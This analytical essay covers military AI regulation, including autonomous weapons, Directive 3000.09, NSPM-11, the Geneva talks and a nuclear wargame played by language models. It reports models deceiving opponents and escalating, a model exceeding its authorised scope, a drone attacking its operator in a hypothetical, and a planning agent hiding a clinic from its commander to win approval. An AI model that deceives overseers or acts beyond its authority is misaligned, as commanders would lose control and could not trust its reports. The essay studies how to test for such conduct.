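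A manufacturer that builds a follow-up agent on such a model may never see those assessments. The FDA has suggested a voluntary file in which model developers would give the agency confidential information about training, known failures and safeguards. Hall Render stresses that the device maker would still have to prove that its own product is safe. The file could include results on whether the model resists being stopped or exceeds its instructions. The FDA could use those results to decide what to look for in the finished agent, but the agent would still need its own tests, because the hospital's instructions and measures of success can give the same model new reasons to misreport.

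## Military AI and the delegation of force

A medical device needs approval from a regulator that neither makes nor uses it, but weapons have no equivalent regulator, and no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In the United States, the Pentagon writes the rules on autonomy in weapons, runs the tests and approves the results. Whether its rules can keep a system to its task depends partly on which decisions commanders have handed over to the system.

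### What commanders hand over

Homing missiles are the simplest case. An operator picks a ship or a tank and fires, and the missile steers itself to the target. Some missiles lock on only after launch, and the crew has to fire them so that the intended target is probably the only one the sensor will detect.

Loitering munitions vary more in their autonomy. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) reports that people mostly flew early versions of the American Switchblade 600 by hand until the final dive. At the other extreme, the Russian V2U can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without a radio link, and Ukrainian intelligence calls it autonomous. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, states that nobody has yet fielded full autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but later states that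 Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Because of this inconsistency, and because Ukrainian intelligence is not a neutral source on Russian weapons, the V2U's real abilities remain uncertain.

Other drones need autonomy only to finish an attack. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine sent small drones against airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens, but a drone that lost its signal could adjust its path, identify and rank targets with its camera, and explode on impact.

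Wood and colleagues think the main worries about such weapons are reliability and mistakes in targeting. They calculate that the 800,000 image frames used to train South Korea's anti-tank missile would make less than ten hours of film. They ask whether that is enough for a weapon that will probably kill the people inside its targets.

An army can choose how much to delegate to the same weapon. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator watches and can intervene. But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final decision on each attack. An army could drop that restriction without building a new drone. It can also be hard for outsiders to tell how much an army has delegated. A 2021 UN report described the possible use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones, operating without a data link, against retreating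 forces in Libya. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this.

Militaries delegate part of the analysis before an attack to decision-support systems. Israel's Lavender assigns people a risk score based on phone records, social media connections and how often they move house, and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action. A companion system, Gospel, identifies buildings, tunnels and other structures to strike. Wood and colleagues note that most public information about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Israel maintains that a human always approves lethal action, and has compared its software to a glorified Excel sheet.

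The Pentagon's Agent Network, announced in June 2026, would extend this kind of support from lists of targets to whole courses of action. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, promised that human judgement would stay "at the center of every targeting decision", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV.

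### Choosing a target and choosing a mission

Some of these systems choose their own targets, but people set the mission for all of them and decide whether to fight, whom to fight and what would count as winning.

Having a human set the mission is more reassuring when the mission is narrow. The order "Destroy any of these six radar types inside this box before 14:00" leaves the munition little to decide, so the commander can foresee the results. If the order is "Destroy enemy vehicles in this province until further notice", the munition chooses what to attack for weeks, among traffic that nobody had seen when the commander gave the order, and the commander cannot foresee the results.

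Software that nominates targets can also affect the mission without choosing it. An army might order strikes on "enemy fighters" and use a system like Lavender to find them. Whoever designs the system's scoring then helps decide who counts as a fighter, because a man who often changes his phone or address may score highly for reasons unrelated to the war. This is goal interpretation, and the officers who approve the strikes may never see it. Badly chosen features are enough to cause it, even if the software has no aim of its own.

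### Language models as strategists

Governments could also ask an AI system what the mission should be. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), by a scholar at King's College London, reports the most detailed recent experiment on this. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a crisis. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

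On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Neither could see the other's choice before making its own. The 30 actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them for his analysis, with 0 for a return to the starting positions, 450 for the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 for all-out war, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions. The program occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and told only the side whose choice it had replaced.

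At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of games reached threats of a strategic nuclear strike. All-out war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident turned a lesser nuclear step by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. Eight of the available actions involved some concession, but no model chose one, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

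| Model | Won–lost without a deadline | Won–lost with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79% |

GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in scenarios with a deadline. Its most aggressive action in a typical game rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) to 900 (beyond a threat of strategic attack). If deadlines made no difference, a split in wins and losses as lopsided as GPT-5.2's would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Payne concedes that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Even so, a commander who adds a deadline to a request might get a more aggressive plan.

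The models also deceived each other. Claude's minor steps matched its announcements 84% of the time, but for steps in the middle of the scale, in 70% of cases it went further than it had announced. Claude deceived the other models on behalf of the country it was playing, and none of the deception was directed against the person running the experiment.

GPT-5.2's restraint is more relevant to the question of independent goals. In the games without a deadline, it kept holding back even though it was losing and could describe how its opponents were exploiting it. When it did choose nuclear strikes, it tried to confine them to military targets. Payne suggests that training on human ratings gave it a preference against escalation that was not in the game's instructions, though he can't confirm this from outside OpenAI. If he is right, this preference competed with the model's assigned task, and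 a deadline was enough to weaken the preference. Most people would welcome it, but a general who read only the instructions would not have known about it.

The experiment is weak evidence about how models would advise a real government. Its scenarios pushed towards conflict. They described one leader as unpredictable, and Claude justified one nuclear threat by citing the instruction that "this opportunity may not come again". No humans played the same games, so Payne compares the models with the historical record, though he cites an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The companies have since released newer models, and Payne says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

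The games also did not test obedience, because the models played national leaders and nobody could order them to stand down. Researchers could test it by casting the models as generals and having a president call off the attack while they are winning.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rules are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The department first issued the directive in 2012, and the 2023 version sorts weapons by who selects the target:

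- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon does the same, but lets people intervene and stop an attack before it causes unacceptable damage.

A "specific target group" must be a particular group, such as a certain formation of enemy tanks, not a type of tank. A munition that searches for any radar of a type on a stored list is therefore autonomous, even though people wrote the list. The table shows how the directive would probably classify American versions of some of these systems.

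| System | Who selects the target | Probable category |
|---|---|---|
| Homing missile | The operator | Semi-autonomous |
| Spiderweb drone that has lost its link | The operator, if the chosen group was specific enough | Semi-autonomous |
| Harpy | The munition, from a stored list | Autonomous |
| Goalkeeper, the automatic gun on warships | The gun, within preset limits | Operator-supervised autonomous |
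| Agent Network | A commander, from the agents' suggestions | None, unless it counts as a weapon system |

All the weapons that the directive covers must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that people must decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon but don't have to control it by hand. The US government has described "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgement differs between weapons and situations. This flexibility is reasonable, since a gun that defends a ship against missiles can't wait for the deliberation that a planned strike allows. But the standard sets no minimum, so it is hard to say which weapon would fail it. It also requires less than the meaningful human control that campaigners want.

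The testing rules are more demanding. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", and test again after software changes. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator before continuing. Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it to correct unintended behaviour. For a learned combat policy, this would mean showing that retraining removes a fault without introducing another.

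Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development begins, and again before the armed forces start using them. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms, mission or targets requires a new review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire at equipment rather than people. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for an urgent military need, but a recent law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

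The directive exempts defensive weapons from the additional review by senior officials, though it still requires testing and training for them. The exemption is understandable, but it covers the kind of situation in which Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

The directive doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, the Congressional Research Service points out, although some news reports have said it does. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the United States doesn't currently authorise fully autonomous weapons for attack, and cites no known reports that the country has deployed any. It adds that the Pentagon has never directly said so.

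The directive, which sets the Pentagon's main rules on autonomy, excludes mines, unguided munitions, unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and any system that isn't a weapon. Because of the cyber exclusion, the rules wouldn't cover a military agent that carried out attacks like those of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face or GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks. They probably also wouldn't cover an agent that plans strikes but leaves the launch to someone else, since the directive excludes systems that aren't weapons.

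### The April doctrine and the June memorandum

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets. It didn't announce the change, which Bloomberg reported in June. According to NDTV, a new chapter describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

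The doctrine also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for complying with the law of war. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This statement describes current practice and doesn't set a limit for later, so it is compatible with the new chapter, which is about future use.

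More automation could prevent some mistakes. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that software might compare each proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to check. That would help with a building that had recently become a clinic. If the check ran separately from the planning agent, the agent couldn't hide the clinic by leaving it out of a summary.

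On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. No new version has appeared in public sources, but one may exist, since the Pentagon changed its targeting doctrine without telling the public. By law, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive, so legislators might know before the public does.

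On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. CSIS reports that the Pentagon's existing group for autonomous warfare started in late 2025 with $225 million, and that the budget request for 2027 was about $54 billion.

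### Where the weapon ends

CSIS argues that the updated directive should define an autonomous weapon differently. Software increasingly gathers the sensor data, assigns targets to drones and decides when to strike, though people still think of the drone or missile as the weapon. Ukraine's Delta system already combines video, satellite images, acoustic sensor data and civilian reports. If the software that commands a hundred drones decides when to attack, a review of each drone will leave out the most important part, which is that software.

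CSIS would count any agent as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or directs other munitions. CSIS wants the United States to experiment with autonomy now, because Russia is learning from its own use of these weapons, so the definition is not meant to slow that work.

The definition CSIS proposes would exclude a planning agent that recommends strikes to a commander, because the agent doesn't engage anything without further intervention. Yet its advice can lead to many deaths, and CSIS expects the definition to cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". The agent would come under the rules only when someone removed the requirement for the commander's approval, so officials would first review it after the army had come to depend on it.

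A definition based on consequences would close this gap, but it would also cover the software behind weather forecasts, maps and maintenance schedules, since all of these can contribute to a strike. If three senior officials had to approve all of that software, they would have little time to review each program.

Just Security favours a smaller update. It argues that the directive's categories are basically sound but that the Pentagon should explain how they apply to difficult cases. In one example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It isn't clear whether the drones may still hunt them one by one. At 30 km/h, a tank could be 10 km away when the drones take off, so the drones might have to search more than 300 square kilometres, and any tank they found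 might belong to someone else.

The directive already rules out general classes and types of target, so Just Security seems mistaken in calling it unclear whether "any armored vehicle" could count as a specific target group. The scattered tank formation is a better objection, because the operator did choose a specific group but the drones can no longer identify which tanks were in it. The directive's rule about breaking off the attack or asking an operator could settle this case, but only if the drones can detect that the group no longer exists.

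Just Security agrees with CSIS that AI agents in planning and command need a clearer place in the rules, but they disagree, mostly about whether to extend the definition of "weapon" to cover them. A separate category for software that selects or recommends targets might work better than either proposal. Reviews in that category would depend on how many of the software's recommendations people can actually check, so an agent that proposes three strikes a day to a planning staff would face lighter rules than one that proposes a thousand.

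### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over who decides what an AI model may do in war. Anthropic provides its Claude models for the Pentagon's classified networks, and the armed forces have used them in operations against Iran. The company insisted that the technology wasn't reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Just Security notes that the dispute also covered other topics.

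NSPM-11 appeared about four months later. It doesn't name Anthropic, but it directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year.

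The government argues that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how a country fights, and that a supplier shouldn't be able to switch off a system during a war. CSIS similarly recommends that the government own command software, partly to protect it from "CEO-level decisions". The case for the company is that it knows its model's failures better than its customers do, and that limits set by a supplier outside the chain of command still hold when commanders are under pressure to relax their own.

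The two sides are closer on current practice than their dispute suggests, because the Pentagon also says that humans make the critical decisions. They disagree about whether the Pentagon should be free to change that later. The April doctrine, which the Pentagon approved after the dispute began, makes this question somewhat urgent.

The clause about suppliers also affects how operators can correct a system. It has a clear benefit for an army, which under the memorandum must know of and agree to any change of model, whereas a hospital may not notice when a company changes the model behind its follow-up agent. But a company might discover after delivery that its model sometimes exceeds its authorised scope, as OpenAI reportedly found with GPT-6.1 Astra before release. A hospital's supplier could switch the model off, while a military supplier would first have to persuade the government, perhaps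 during a campaign. The government would then need its own way to test the claim quickly and a ready substitute for the faulty model.

### The talks in Geneva

Outside the United States, the main effort to regulate these weapons has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty from 1980 that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They opened a review conference in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and agreed on a result early on 21 November.

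A group of government experts had already agreed on elements that an international instrument might contain. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement. The conference instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the members settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

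Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, the Turkish outlet A News reported. The result fell short of Secretary-General António Guterres's call for a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that it must come before armies grow used to the weapons. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots warn of indiscriminate attacks, biased algorithms and unlawful killings for which nobody would be held accountable. The UN's human rights office adds that armed groups and criminals could obtain autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibit them. Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully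 control, and to restrict the rest.

The International Committee of the Red Cross makes a narrower argument based on the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, take precautions and avoid disproportionate harm. A News explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The Red Cross argues that this makes the weapon's effects hard to predict and limit, and so makes it hard to comply with those laws. It proposes banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans, and limiting the development and use of all others. The second ban probably wouldn't cover the Harpy, because it attacks radars. Whether the Harpy is too unpredictable might depend on the size of the area its crew set and who else was in it.

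The United States has opposed both a ban on autonomous weapons and a mandate to negotiate binding rules. In a 2018 paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes, it argued that automated targeting can make attacks more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. American officials have also said the country may have to develop such weapons if its competitors do. Opponents of new rules can point out that the laws of war already apply to every weapon, autonomous or not.

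Accuracy doesn't fully answer the Red Cross's objection to unpredictable weapons. A weapon might hit fewer civilians on average than a tired crew, yet occasionally make a mistake that no crew would make and no commander could foresee. But a ban on unpredictable weapons could keep a safer one out of use if states defined "unpredictable" too broadly. Neither side can settle this without evidence about how particular weapons fail, and armies keep most of that evidence secret.

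Press accounts describe Russia's tactics better than its reasons. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report that relies on the Guardian, describes Russia as obstructing tougher limits by dragging out the talks. The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block what most want. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. At the conference itself, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states in favour of a treaty, and LB.ua puts the number above 100. Ukraine, which uses autonomy in its own drones, was among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one.

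Supporters could take the issue to the General Assembly, as Stop Killer Robots has suggested. They would avoid the veto there, but a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the countries with the most advanced weapons might stay out.

### Rules about results and rules about aims

Directive 3000.09 is meant to prevent "unintended engagements", which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. This definition applies whatever the cause, so it would cover the drone that killed its operator in Colonel Hamilton's hypothetical story. But neither the directive nor the other rules were written to find a weapon with aims of its own. A tester who followed the directive might discover the attack on the operator without examining the scoring rule that rewarded it.

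Concentrating on results is reasonable when testing the Harpy and other munitions with written rules, because the main danger is that a rule matches the wrong target. Testers of a learned combat policy also have to create situations in which the intended aim and a likely substitute would lead to different actions, such as when an enemy aircraft surrenders while still within range. The mandatory search for emergent behaviour could include such tests, but the directive doesn't require them.

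NSPM-11 comes closer to addressing a system's aims. It requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt, whether or not it is a weapon, to be "controllable" and "steerable". Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Steerability is the ability to shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. The steerability requirement applies to the planning agent, which the directive probably misses.

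However, the memorandum sets no test for steerability, and nobody yet knows how to verify it in a large language model. The memorandum told the agencies to submit standard testing methods within 120 days, by early October, for officials to review before any publication. Its definition also doesn't rule out an agent that pursues every objective it receives but has another of its own, such as getting its plans approved.

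The Red Cross's ban on unpredictable weapons could apply to a weapon with a hidden aim, since such a weapon would eventually do something its commander didn't expect. The ban would help only if someone recognised the unpredictability before the weapon caused harm. A planning agent would fall outside both the ban and the directive because it doesn't attack anything itself.

The planning agent's most likely unintended goal is getting its plans approved, and an army could test for this without waiting for new rules. It could have the agent plan the same strike on radars near a clinic twice, changing only what it tells the agent about the commander. In the first version, the commander rejects any plan that endangers a medical building, and in the second, he has approved similar strikes before. An agent that serves its commander should mention the clinic in both summaries, and most prominently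 in the first. If it mentions the clinic only in the second, it is working to get its plans approved.
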